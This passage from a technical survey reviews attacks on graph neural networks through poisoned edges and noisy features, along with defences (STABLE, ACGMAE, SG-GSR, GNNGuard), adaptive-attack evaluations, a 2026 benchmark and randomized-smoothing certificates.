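3. Compare the encoder's representations. Remove edges between dissimilar nodes, and link each node to the k nodes most similar to it.
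4. Train a modified GCN, which gives more weight to neighbours with many edges, on the new graph and the learned representations.

The first step is imprecise even with clean features. After Metattack changed 20% of Cora's edges, this step removed 691 false edges and 1,014 true ones. The learned representations identify false edges more accurately. When Li and colleagues set each method to remove about 1,000 edges, 58% of the edges STABLE removed were false, compared with 44% for the Jaccard filter.

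Shen and colleagues tested STABLE with noisy features, with edges changed by Metattack, and with both:

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Noise only | Edges only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 82.19 | 62.57 | 66.36 | 58.10 |
| Cora, STABLE | 83.05 | 75.79 | 77.43 | 48.07 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 72.71 | 66.40 | 62.90 | 60.13 |
| Citeseer, STABLE | 74.86 | 69.52 | 70.71 | 53.47 |
| PubMed, GCN | 86.31 | 68.49 | 74.55 | 62.57 |
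| PubMed, STABLE | 84.48 | 74.51 | 75.25 | 55.80 |

On all three graphs, STABLE did better than the GCN under each attack alone but worse when the attacks were combined. On Cora, STABLE lost 7.3 points with noise alone and 5.6 with false edges alone, but 35 with the two together. The GCN lost 24 points under the combined attack, less than the sum of its losses under the separate attacks.

A likely reason is that STABLE's encoder averages each paper's features with those of its neighbours. If the edges are true, the noise in the features partly cancels and the learned similarities remain useful. But if the noise causes the first filter to miss false edges, the encoder averages features across topics, and STABLE then adds new edges based on the resulting similarities. Nobody has tested these steps separately under an attack on both edges and features.

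On Cora, In and colleagues found a similar result. Under both attacks together, STABLE reached 52.2%, while SuperGAT, an attention network without a special defence, reached 56.5%. STABLE was also worse on PubMed, but it was about a point better on Citeseer and four points better on a graph of Amazon products.

### ACGMAE

Shen and colleagues designed their masked autoencoder, ACGMAE, for dual attacks and train it without labels. It minimises

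L_F + αL_adv + βL_E + λL_C,

where α, β and λ set the weights of the last three parts:

- L_F is GraphMAE's scaled cosine error for the features of hidden nodes.
- L_adv is the same error after an adversary has deleted more features.
- L_E is the squared error between the decoder's edge probabilities and the attacked adjacency matrix.
- L_C is a contrastive loss between the attacked graph and a second graph, which joins each node to the k nodes with the most similar features.

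The adversary computes the gradient of the loss L_F for every feature and zeroes the features with the lowest gradients, up to a budget. If the gradient for a word is −0.2, deleting the word changes its entry from 1 to 0 and raises the loss by about 0.2.

This rule suits features that are all 0 or 1. In a noisy paper, about half of the entries are negative. Setting a negative entry to zero increases it, which lowers the loss if the gradient is also negative. The adversary therefore makes some changes in the wrong direction on exactly the papers the attacker has altered.

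### Weighting each neighbour

Where GRACE has a single positive for each node, ACGMAE also uses the node's neighbours in the attacked graph, some of which may be false. It estimates how likely each neighbour is to be a true positive:

1. Sort the codes into clusters with k-means.
2. For each node i, compute the probability of belonging to the cluster with centre r, which is proportional to exp(−‖hᵢ − r‖²/2σ²).
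3. Give the pair i and j the weight Sᵢⱼ, the cosine similarity between their two lists of cluster probabilities.

The loss for node i is −log[P/(P + N)], with

P = e^(s(hᵢ,zᵢ)/τ) + Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ e^(s(hᵢ,hⱼ)/τ).

Here hᵢ is the node's code in the attacked graph, zᵢ is its code in the similarity graph, and j runs over its neighbours. N is the sum of the same exponentials, without weights, over both graphs. Each graph's sum includes every node except i and its neighbours in that graph.

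The two triangles from the discussion of false edges show how the weights work. One triangle has nodes with the value +1, the other has nodes with −1, and a false edge joins them. With two clusters centred at +1 and −1 and σ = 1, a node at +1 belongs to the first cluster with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 and to the second with probability 0.12. Its true neighbours have the same probabilities and get a weight of 1. The false neighbour has them in reverse order, so its weight is

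(2 × 0.88 × 0.12) / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.27.

ACGMAE computes the weights after message passing, however, when the false edge has already affected the codes. One layer of plain averaging moves its endpoints to 0.5 and −0.5, and the cluster centres to 0.83 and −0.83:

| Codes | Cluster probabilities of the attacked node | Weight of a true neighbour | Weight of the false neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
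| Before averaging | 0.88 and 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| After one layer | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

A smaller σ separates true neighbours from false ones better. With σ = 0.5, the false neighbour's weight after one layer is 0.07. But if the attacker adds enough edges to move the node into the wrong cluster, its false neighbours get higher weights than its true ones.

Even when a false edge has a low weight, the loss within the attacked graph still draws the node's code slightly towards the false neighbour's. The similarity graph can counteract this if the two nodes have dissimilar features and are not neighbours there. The false neighbour's code from that graph then appears in N, and the loss pushes the node's code away from it. GRACE would treat the false neighbour as a negative in both views.

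### Results under dual attack

Shen and colleagues changed 25% of the edges with Metattack and added noise at a rate of 50%, following the protocol of In and colleagues. They trained each encoder on the attacked graph, then trained a simple classifier on 10% of the nodes, and averaged the results over five runs. The table compares ACGMAE with several other methods, including the adversarial contrastive methods ARIEL and SP-AGCL:

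| Accuracy under both attacks (%) | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 58.10 | 60.13 | 62.57 |
| GraphMAE | 65.74 | 59.89 | 62.23 |
| ARIEL | 65.01 | 52.94 | 62.87 |
| SP-AGCL | 65.16 | 69.39 | 51.75 |
| ACGMAE | 74.55 | 72.61 | 65.74 |

ACGMAE beat the next-best method by 8.8 points on Cora, 3.2 on Citeseer and 2.9 on PubMed. (The paper's text gives 2.6 for Citeseer and 2.8 for PubMed.) On PubMed, its accuracy was only about three points higher than the undefended GCN's and almost 20 points lower than without an attack.

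On Citeseer, ACGMAE scored 71.46% with noise alone and 72.61% with noise and false edges, and SP-AGCL also gained about a point. False edges should not help, so differences of this size may come from random variation or tuning.

In a clustering test with 15% of the edges changed, ACGMAE had a normalised mutual information of 0.48 on Cora and 0.41 on Citeseer. STABLE came second with 0.33 on both graphs. STABLE therefore did not collapse as it had in classification, but the clustering test also had fewer false edges.

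### Which parts of ACGMAE help

Shen and colleagues started from GraphMAE and added the other parts one at a time:

| Accuracy (%) | Cora, noise | Cora, edges | Cora, both | Citeseer, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked features only | 71.73 | 72.85 | 65.74 | 59.89 |
| Adversarial mask added | 72.54 | 75.77 | 67.71 | 66.84 |
| Edge reconstruction added | 74.51 | 76.21 | 68.11 | 68.29 |
| Contrastive part added | 81.01 | 81.46 | 74.55 | 72.61 |

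On Cora under both attacks, the contrastive part contributed the most, 6.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the adversarial mask and 0.4 for edge reconstruction. On Citeseer, the mask contributed 7.0 points and the contrastive part 4.3.

The parts do not always help most against the attack they were meant for. On Cora, the adversarial feature mask helped more against false edges than against noisy features. The contrastive part, which includes weights for doubtful edges, added 6.5 points under feature noise and 5.3 under changed edges. It may work largely by drawing linked papers together, which averages out their separate noise. The experiment adds the similarity graph and the neighbour weights together, so it does not show how much the weights contribute.

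### Why random noise is a mild test

The noise in these experiments is large but points in random directions. On Cora its length is about 19, but it typically moves a paper's features by only 0.5 in any one direction. An attacker who knew which direction favours a wrong class could move them just as far that way with a change 38 times smaller. Independent noise also partly cancels when a layer averages over neighbours, unlike changes that all point the same way.

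The same difference matters for the reconstruction targets, because ACGMAE learns to rebuild the *attacked* features. If it recovered a noisy paper's true words perfectly, the cosine similarity with the target would be only 4.2/19.4 = 0.22. Noisy targets make training less efficient, but the model cannot learn to predict random noise from a paper's neighbours. If an attacker instead added the same misleading words to a group of linked papers, the decoder could learn the pattern.

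The similarity graph and the edge targets also come from attacked data. Metattack does not account for any of these parts. Shen and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, such as one that moves nodes into the wrong cluster so that false neighbours get high weights.

### SG-GSR: a second source of evidence about edges

SG-GSR, the supervised method of In and colleagues, reduces the dependence on features by also judging edges from the graph's structure:

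1. For each edge, compute the similarity of the endpoints' features and the similarity of their node2vec vectors. Node2vec, like DeepWalk, learns from random walks and ignores features.
2. Keep only the edges that rank high on both measures.
3. Train SuperGAT on the remaining graph, both to classify nodes and to distinguish edges from random pairs.
4. During training, add edges between nodes that have similar features or positions and similar predicted classes, and train the edge predictor separately on groups of edges with different node degrees.
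5. Apply the trained network to the full attacked graph, where it should pay little attention to false edges.

Feature noise does not affect the node2vec vectors, though false edges do. When In and colleagues changed only the edges in PubMed, choosing edges by features gave 87.2% accuracy and choosing them by structure gave 83.8%. When they also added feature noise, choosing by features gave 64.4% and choosing by structure gave 66.0%. Using both measures matched or slightly exceeded the better single measure in each case.

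On Cora, they also added the method's parts one at a time:

| Accuracy on Cora (%) | Edges | Edges and noise |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGAT alone | 62.6 | 56.5 |
| Trained on the selected edges | 80.6 | 58.6 |
| Likely edges added | 82.1 | 64.3 |
| Separate training by degree | 83.4 | 67.6 |

Selecting edges added 18 points when the features were clean but only 2 when they were noisy. Most of the gain under both attacks came from the later steps, which help nodes that have few reliable neighbours left. Adding random edges instead of likely ones lowered accuracy to 49.9%.

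SG-GSR's final 67.6% was two points above the best competing method, RSGNN, which judges edges by features. On PubMed, it led RSGNN by only 0.3 points. SG-GSR has nevertheless remained a strong baseline. In 2026, Wang and colleagues described RGDM's gains over it as modest.

In and colleagues also built a more realistic dual attack from Amazon reviews. Nodes are products, edges join products that share a reviewer, and features are words from the reviews. They simulated 100 fraudsters who copied existing reviews onto randomly chosen products, which added both false edges and irrelevant words. On garden products, SG-GSR's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 83.3% and SuperGAT's from 86.0% to 81.8%, leaving SG-GSR only 1.5 points ahead. On pet supplies, it finished 1.3 points ahead. RSGNN did worse than SuperGAT on both graphs, although it had done well under Gaussian noise.

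Shen and colleagues cite SG-GSR but did not include it in their comparison. ACGMAE's published accuracies under both attacks are seven points higher than SG-GSR's on Cora, six points higher on Citeseer and about the same on PubMed. Both papers split the nodes in the same proportions, and STABLE scored slightly lower on Cora and Citeseer in Shen and colleagues' tests than in the SG-GSR paper, so an easier attack probably does not explain ACGMAE's lead. Only a test of both methods on the same attacked graphs would settle this.

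### DEGNN: separate encoders for edges and features

*DEGNN* (Hasegawa, Yun and colleagues, 2024) uses two encoders, called experts. Both are one-layer GCNs that learn by contrasting the graph with three randomly altered versions, one with changed edges, one with shuffled features and one with both. The feature expert produces new node representations. The edge expert removes a fixed share of the edges, those with the least similar endpoints, and adds the same number between the most similar unconnected nodes. A GCN then classifies the nodes from the new representations and edges.

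Separate weights let each encoder specialise, but both receive the same noisy features and false edges. The edge expert still evaluates edges using representations it computes from the attacked features, without an independent source of evidence such as SG-GSR's random walks.

In tests on Cora and Citeseer, Hasegawa and colleagues randomly replaced up to 15% of the edges and added Gaussian noise to every node. DEGNN had the highest accuracy at every level of feature noise. When edges were replaced, with or without feature noise, its accuracy was the highest or close to it, mainly when up to 10% of the edges were replaced. STABLE lost the least accuracy to random edge changes but was again very vulnerable to feature noise.

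These conditions are milder than a Metattack on 25% of the edges. The largest noise on 0/1 features has a standard deviation of 0.15, less than a third of that in the SG-GSR tests, though it affects all nodes. The experiments show that DEGNN tolerates poor data, but they do not test it against an attacker.

### Dual attacks on graphs with text

Recent work has moved to graphs whose nodes carry whole texts, which a language model converts into features. An attacker can misspell, replace or rephrase words in these texts instead of adding numerical noise to the features. Ma and colleagues found that poisoning both edges and text harmed such models more than poisoning either alone. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra likewise report that attacks on edges or text alone cause modest losses.

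Ma and colleagues' defence uses the language model's representations to clean the edges. It substantially improved robustness and sometimes made accuracy higher than on the clean graph. The defence still judges edges by features, but the text attacks in their study were meant to preserve meaning, so the representations may remain useful where noisy word counts would not. An attack that also changed the meaning would be a harder test.

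Which attack does more harm depends on the model. *ZeroGAR* (2026) tested models on graphs that they had not been trained for, and measured the average share of accuracy that each type lost:

| Type of model | Changed edges (%) | Changed text (%) | Added nodes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network makes the prediction | 18.37 | 8.28 | 19.22 |
| Language model reads the graph as text | 3.10 | 21.19 | 0.69 |
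| Language model reads encoded graph tokens | 2.45 | 20.27 | 7.01 |

The language models usually receive the target node's own text, so they can often ignore bad neighbours. But when an attacker changes that text, the models lose their main source of information. A language model that looks robust to false edges may therefore be vulnerable to changed text instead.

*TrustGLM* (2025) tested data augmentation and adversarial training on language models that use graphs, and concluded that neither defence alone was enough against attacks on text, edges and prompts. A few newer methods address edges and text together. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2025) finds that existing models that are more robust to one kind of attack tend to be less robust to the other, and proposes SFT-auto, a single model intended to balance robustness to both. *Towards Robust Text-Attributed Federated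 Graph Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Its attack first changes influential edges and then adjusts the text representations. Its defence, STRUM, combines adversarial training by each party with a more cautious way of merging the parties' models, and they report that it consistently improved robustness on five datasets.

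## How robustness is tested and which defences hold up

Many of the tests described so far used transfer attacks, which are computed on an undefended model. Adaptive attacks, which are computed on the defended model, usually give a tighter upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, and certificates give a lower limit.

The same defence can look very different under transfer attacks and adaptive attacks. Suppose a model adds 1 to a paper's score for the word "neuron" and subtracts 1 each for "prime" and "theorem", then averages the scores of the paper and its neighbours. A paper on neural networks and its two neighbours contain "neuron" but neither of the other words, so the average is 1. If an attacker adds edges to two papers that each contain "prime" and "theorem" but not "neuron", these new neighbours score −2 each, which lowers the average to −0.2 and changes the prediction.

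Now the defender removes every edge between papers with no words in common. A transfer attack that relies on such edges fails, however many the attacker adds. But an attacker who knows about the filter can choose number theory papers that also contain "neuron". These score −1 and pass the filter, and four of them lower the average to −0.14, so the defence has only raised the number of edges the attacker needs from two to four.

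### Seven defences and the attacks fitted to them

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, which Felix Mujkanovic and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, tested how much this matters in practice. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven to cover the range, usually the most cited, before running any experiments. They left out adversarial training. Three of the seven change the graph itself: Jaccard-GCN filters edges by feature similarity, SVD-GCN keeps only the graph's strongest patterns, and ProGNN learns a new graph during training. The other four change the training or the network:

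- GRAND sets random parts of the features to zero, mixes features over several steps of the graph, and trains a network to make the same predictions for all the resulting copies.
- GNNGuard compares neighbours in every layer and filters out edges between dissimilar ones.
- RGCN represents nodes as normal distributions instead of vectors and gives less weight to features with high variance.
- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with a soft version of the median.

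These defences are hard to attack mainly because some of their parts don't provide useful gradients to guide the search for an attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced or switched off such parts during the search, then tested the resulting graph on the complete defence.

SVD-GCN shows how this works. Nettack wastes much of its budget on edges that the approximation filters out, and gradients through the matrix decomposition are unstable. The adaptive attack writes the changed matrix as A + δA and replaces its approximation with

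LR(A) + δA ∘ S.

LR(A) is the approximation of the clean graph, S measures how well each possible edge fits the graph's strongest patterns, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. An edge that SVD-GCN would erase has a value near zero in S, so the search skips it. Changing 2% of Cora-ML's edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

Attacking ProGNN took more trial and error. Changes computed on one trained copy worked only on models that started from the same random weights, so the attack switched at random between several copies. It also left out ProGNN's low-rank term during the search and started from changes that had already worked against a GCN.

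For poisoning, the study introduced Meta-PGD, which computes gradients through training, as Metattack does, but adjusts all changes together using projected gradient descent. It can therefore revise early choices, and it was often stronger than Metattack. The best attack on single nodes was usually a much simpler search that tried every possible edge change at the target and its neighbours on the defended model, kept the most harmful one and repeated. This search needs no gradients, so it can be used against any defence.

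The effort varied widely. A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

### A score that starts from a model without edges

Accuracy at a single budget can be misleading, since one defence may do better under small attacks and another under large ones. For attacks on the whole test set, Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against the budget, using the strongest attack they had found at each point. Their score is the area

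∫₀^b₀ (c(b) − a) db,

where c(b) is the accuracy at budget b, a is the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges, and b₀ is the budget at which c(b) falls to a. Beyond b₀, the defender would do better to throw the graph away. They rescaled the area so that 0% corresponds to the network without edges and 100% to perfect accuracy.

Suppose a defence has a clean accuracy of 84% and a network without edges reaches 60%. If a transfer attack lowers the defence's accuracy in a straight line to 60% at a budget of 10%, the area between that line and the 60% baseline is ½ × 24 × 10 = 120. If an adaptive attack causes the same straight-line drop at a budget of 6%, the area is 72, or 40% smaller. At a budget of 5%, accuracy is 72% under the transfer attack and 64% under the adaptive one, a difference of eight points.

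The study also found an average reduction of 40% when it replaced transfer attacks with adaptive ones. This average includes attacks on single nodes, for which the score is the area under the whole curve. The reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases. As the example shows, a 40% reduction does not mean that accuracy fell by 40 percentage points.

Under attacks on the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and the soft median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML, so a ranking on one graph may not hold on another.

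Poorly chosen hyperparameters are unlikely to explain these results, because Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned both the defences and the GCN to resist their adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy.

A more serious objection is that real attackers rarely know a model's weights and every detail of its defence. According to the study, this is why transfer attacks matter for security. But partial knowledge can be enough. In the filter example, the attacker only had to know that the defender compares words. In the study, changes computed on one defence, especially ProGNN, often worked well against others.

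### Reusing attacks made for other defences

The study also published its changed graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence is not robust if its accuracy collapses on any of them, but passing is inconclusive because attacks usually work best on the model they were made for. This was true in 15 of 16 comparisons. For example, an adaptive attack designed for SVD-GCN broke it completely, but SVD-GCN would partly pass the test if the collection left out the graphs made for it.

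Song, Li and colleagues (2025) used these graphs in *GPROMPTSHIELD* for what they call adaptive attacks. Their method adapts a pretrained graph model to a new task without changing the model, by adding a "prompt", a small set of learned numbers, to the node features. One version gives different prompts to nodes that look vulnerable, such as those with few or dissimilar neighbours. The other uses the known labels to train a network that ignores the graph's edges, then fits the prompt to that network's most confident predictions for unlabelled nodes.

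They tested both versions on graphs made to defeat SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. With GraphMAE as the pretrained model and five labels per class, the version with predicted labels stayed between 63% and 66% accuracy in all eight tests. This is useful evidence of resistance to varied attacks, but all of them were transfer attacks, designed against other defences rather than the new method. An adaptive attacker would look for edges that make vulnerable nodes look safe, or that harm the fixed model even when the predicted labels are correct.

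Adversarially trained networks have no filter to get around, so a gradient attack that uses the model's own weights is a more natural test for them. Gosch and colleagues evaluated GPRGNN this way, and Lee and Park attacked their purifier and classifier together. The gains in both studies are therefore more credible than gains measured only with Metattack on a surrogate model.

### The 2026 benchmark

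The benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026 covers the case where neither the attacker nor the defender knows the other's method. About 78% of its 453,461 experiments were training runs to find good settings for the models. Earlier studies often attacked models with fixed settings, although users would normally tune them first. Tuning changed the attacks' misclassification rates by about five percentage points on average and by up to 19 in individual tests.

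Many earlier studies chose target nodes by Nettack's protocol, which takes ten nodes that the model classifies most confidently, ten that it barely classifies correctly and 20 random ones. The benchmark uses ten of each kind and adds the ten correctly classified nodes with the most neighbours and the ten with the fewest. Choosing some targets by their number of neighbours lowered misclassification rates by almost ten percentage points on average, because it is hard to make the model misclassify nodes with many neighbours.

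Ngo and colleagues also added a simple baseline attack, L1D-RND, which uses neither gradients nor a surrogate model. For each change, it randomly decides whether to add or delete an edge at the target. To add an edge, it randomly samples nodes not connected to the target and picks the one with the most neighbours. To delete one, it samples the target's original neighbours and picks the one whose surroundings have the largest total feature values.

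This baseline was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models on the citation graphs, but against defended models it was the strongest in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Each set of 45 covers three graphs, three defences and five budgets. The baseline came first in 26 of the 30 settings that used GRAND, so much of its success may come from that one defence.

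When an attack that hardly searches beats attacks that optimise each change, the optimised attacks must be well short of the worst case for the defended model. This is probably because they chose their edges using an undefended surrogate model, and the defences are good at removing such edges.

The next table shows the share of targets that each model misclassified after one change at test time, averaged over the seven attacks. RUNG reduces the weight of edges between nodes with very different representations. A dash means the benchmark has no result.

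| Model | Cora (%) | Citeseer (%) | PubMed (%) | Squirrel (%) | Chameleon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 26.7 | 25.4 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| RGCN | 26.8 | 22.0 | 31.4 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 20.8 | 19.6 | 28.5 | – | – |
| GCORN | 22.3 | 19.5 | – | 18.1 | 15.3 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.6 | – | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 31.4 | 0.0 |

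GNNGuard was the best defence on the three citation graphs. Even with five changes per target, its average misclassification rate was 17.6%, compared with 55.6% for RGCN. RGCN was hardly better than an undefended GCN on Cora and PubMed.

GNNGuard was also one of the seven defences in the 2022 study, all of which lost much of their reported robustness under adaptive attacks. This is compatible with its rank in the benchmark, which deliberately leaves out attacks built for a particular defence. The rank is good evidence that GNNGuard stops attackers who do not know about it, but little evidence that it stops those who do.

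Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on some of the models they attacked and found only marginal differences from the transferred version. But a general gradient search can fail against a filter. If GNNGuard gives an edge no weight, a small change to that edge does not affect the output, so the gradient is zero. This is why the 2022 attacks switched off such thresholds during the search. The 2022 work also found that deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, because its filter can remove false edges but cannot restore deleted ones.

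### When a model ignores the graph

On Chameleon, a heterophilous graph of Wikipedia pages where linked pages tend to have dissimilar features, GNNGuard deleted every edge. Its result was perfect because no edge change could then affect its predictions.

The benchmark's measure cannot detect this problem, because it attacks only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model's predictions never change under attack, it gets a perfect result whether it classifies 30% or 90% of all pages correctly. The 2022 score would give about 0% to a model that deletes every edge, since such a model is no better than a network without edges.

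GNNGuard's low misclassification rates on the citation graphs may also be partly due to ignoring edges. It misclassified some targets there, so it must have kept some edges, but a filter that removes many edges also makes the model less dependent on the graph. To show whether a defence uses edges carefully or barely uses them, a test has to report clean accuracy and compare it with that of a network without edges.

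The benchmark also reports that defences work better on heterophilous graphs, and suggests that these graphs are more resistant to attack. However, the undefended GCN has higher misclassification rates on the heterophilous graphs Squirrel and Chameleon than on the citation graphs, which suggests the opposite. Defences built for homophily may discard much of a heterophilous graph. One passage in the paper treats GRAND's fall in misclassification, from 19.1% on the citation graphs to 3.3% on the heterophilous ones, as a failure of the defence. This rate measures the attacks' success, so a lower value means fewer changed predictions, although a model that has stopped using the edges could also produce it.

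### Certificates by random smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an existing model into one whose predictions come with a robustness guarantee. It makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, runs the model on each, and classifies a node by majority vote. Changing a few edges in the original graph shifts the distribution of these copies only by a limited amount, so it cannot overturn a large enough majority.

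Gosch and colleagues used 100,000 copies. In each copy, an existing edge disappears with probability 0.6, and each unconnected pair gains an edge with probability 0.01. These two numbers determine how large the majority has to be. The calculation for one added edge is as follows:

1. Before the attack, the pair of nodes is unconnected in 99% of the random copies.
2. After the attacker connects the pair, it is unconnected in only 60% of them.
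3. In the worst case, all the votes for the original class come from copies in which the pair is unconnected. A vote share p then shrinks to p × 0.6/0.99 = 0.606p.
4. The original class keeps its majority if 0.606p is above one half, which requires p to be above 82.5%.

The same reasoning gives the vote shares needed for other changes:

| Attacker's changes | Vote share needed (%) |
|---|---|
| One added edge | 82.5 |
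| Two added edges | 98.6 |
| Three added edges | 99.0 |
| Five deleted edges | 95.9 |

This argument holds for any model because it depends only on the votes. The guarantee is probabilistic, since the true vote share is estimated from 100,000 copies. Gosch and colleagues used a significance level of 5% to allow for error in this estimate.

Certified accuracy is the share of nodes for which the vote is both correct and safe. The table shows it for Citeseer, in the inductive setting:

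| Model and training | No changes (%) | Three added edges (%) | Five deleted edges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GCN, adversarial (PR-BCD) | 42.5 | 11.8 | 16.2 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| Soft Median, ordinary | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial (LR-BCD) | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial (PR-BCD) | 71.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

Much of the difference between 1.7% for the GCN and about 70% for the adversarially trained GPRGNN comes from the noise that smoothing adds, rather than from the attack. Smoothing's random copies lower the GCN's clean accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3% before any attack. In the standard Citeseer graph of 3,327 papers, the noise gives each paper about 33 false neighbours and leaves it only about one true neighbour, and a GCN has to average over all of them.

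This noise would not lower the accuracy of a network that ignored the edges, and the network's certified accuracy would be the same for any number of edge changes. GPRGNN comes close to this after training with PR-BCD, as its certified accuracy falls by only half a percentage point when the attacker may add three edges. This fits the finding that PR-BCD training makes the model rely mainly on each node's own features. Certified accuracy, like accuracy under attack, should therefore be compared with that of an edge-free network.

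The certificate also covers a small budget of only three edges added anywhere in the graph, while the attacks on the whole test set made many more changes. The two kinds of result therefore do not give an upper and a lower limit for the same problem. The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so the user has to run the vote for every prediction.

These certificates cover evasion attacks on edges. The same voting method could cover feature changes if the random copies also switched words on and off. The 2019 work on robust training used a different method to certify predictions against word changes. Covering poisoning would require training a separate model on each random copy of the graph, so 100,000 votes would take 100,000 training runs.

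Ngo and colleagues left certificates out of their benchmark because most of the defences had no compatible way to compute them. The most widely used defences are therefore hard to compare on guaranteed robustness.

### Larger graphs

Most of the evidence comes from graphs with fewer than 20,000 nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their main tests on Cora-ML and Citeseer because most of the defences could not handle much larger graphs. The 2026 benchmark has no results for defences on the arXiv citation graph, which has 169,343 papers, because only three attacks and two undefended models finished within the 120-hour limit.

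The attacks still worked at that size. SGA, which searches only a small part of the graph around each target, made a GCN misclassify 36.7% of the targets with one change and 58.7% with five. PR-BCD, computed on a surrogate model, reached 23.3% and 39.3% with the same numbers of changes. Against GraphSAGE, which can keep a node's own features separate from its neighbours', the simple baseline matched or beat PR-BCD for most of the budgets.

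Some defences are also slow to train. On PubMed, GNNGuard took 4.4 seconds to train, while GCORN and RUNG each took more than an hour.

Adversarial training can run on larger graphs, but its benefit varies. On the arXiv graph, it raised accuracy under attack by at most about one percentage point. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles with more mixed neighbourhoods than the citation graphs, the LR-BCD attack lowered a GCN's accuracy to 35.4% by changing 25% of the edges. GPRGNN reached 49.7% with ordinary training and 62.8% with self-training and adversarial training. The large gains on small citation graphs can therefore carry over to some other graphs, but graph size and neighbourhood structure both seem to matter.

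### Features from language models

Features from some language models protect better against poisoned edges than features from others. The table shows results from the March 2026 study by Ma and colleagues. Each entry is a GCN's accuracy after Metattack changed 20% of the edges, with the share of clean accuracy lost in brackets. LLaMA-2 encodes the text directly. E5-Large is a much smaller model, and TAPE combines explanations written by GPT-3.5 with a small model fine-tuned on the task.

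| Features | Cora | PubMed | Amazon products | arXiv, 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word features | 74.6% (7.9%) | 74.1% (14.0%) | 63.8% (3.3%) | 51.0% (11.6%) |
| LLaMA-2 | 77.4% (5.2%) | 73.1% (16.9%) | 81.8% (2.3%) | 64.8% (9.4%) |
| E5-Large | 80.6% (4.5%) | 84.7% (9.0%) | 83.2% (2.0%) | 70.0% (4.2%) |
| TAPE | 78.0% (4.6%) | 84.9% (8.8%) | 84.3% (1.8%) | 71.3% (4.2%) |

Using a large language model to produce node features does not guarantee robustness. On PubMed, LLaMA-2 features lost a larger share of their accuracy under attack than the simple features did. Ma and colleagues also measured how often a paper's nearest neighbours in feature space belonged to its own class. On PubMed, the figure was 76% for both the simple features and LLaMA-2, 92% for TAPE and 93% for E5-Large. The features that best separated the classes on their own also gave the most protection.

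This suggests that the models resisted false edges partly because they relied less on the edges. The study's baseline was a graph network with simple features. A stronger baseline would be a network that used the language model's features without any edges. Comparing the models with it would show how much of their remaining accuracy came from the graph.

The results also do not show whether robustness holds on large graphs or against adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues cut the Amazon and arXiv graphs down to about 12,000 and 13,000 nodes so they could run the attacks. Their attacker knew the texts, the edges and some of the labels, but not the model. But many language models are public, so an attacker could compute the same features and search for edges that do more harm to a network that uses them.

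Better features also give an attacker more to gain from changing the text. After the Metattack on PubMed, a GCN with E5-Large features was 10.6 points more accurate than one with simple features. When the attacker also rephrased the texts, accuracy fell by another 7.6 points with E5-Large features but only 0.7 with simple ones, which reduced the difference to 3.7 points.
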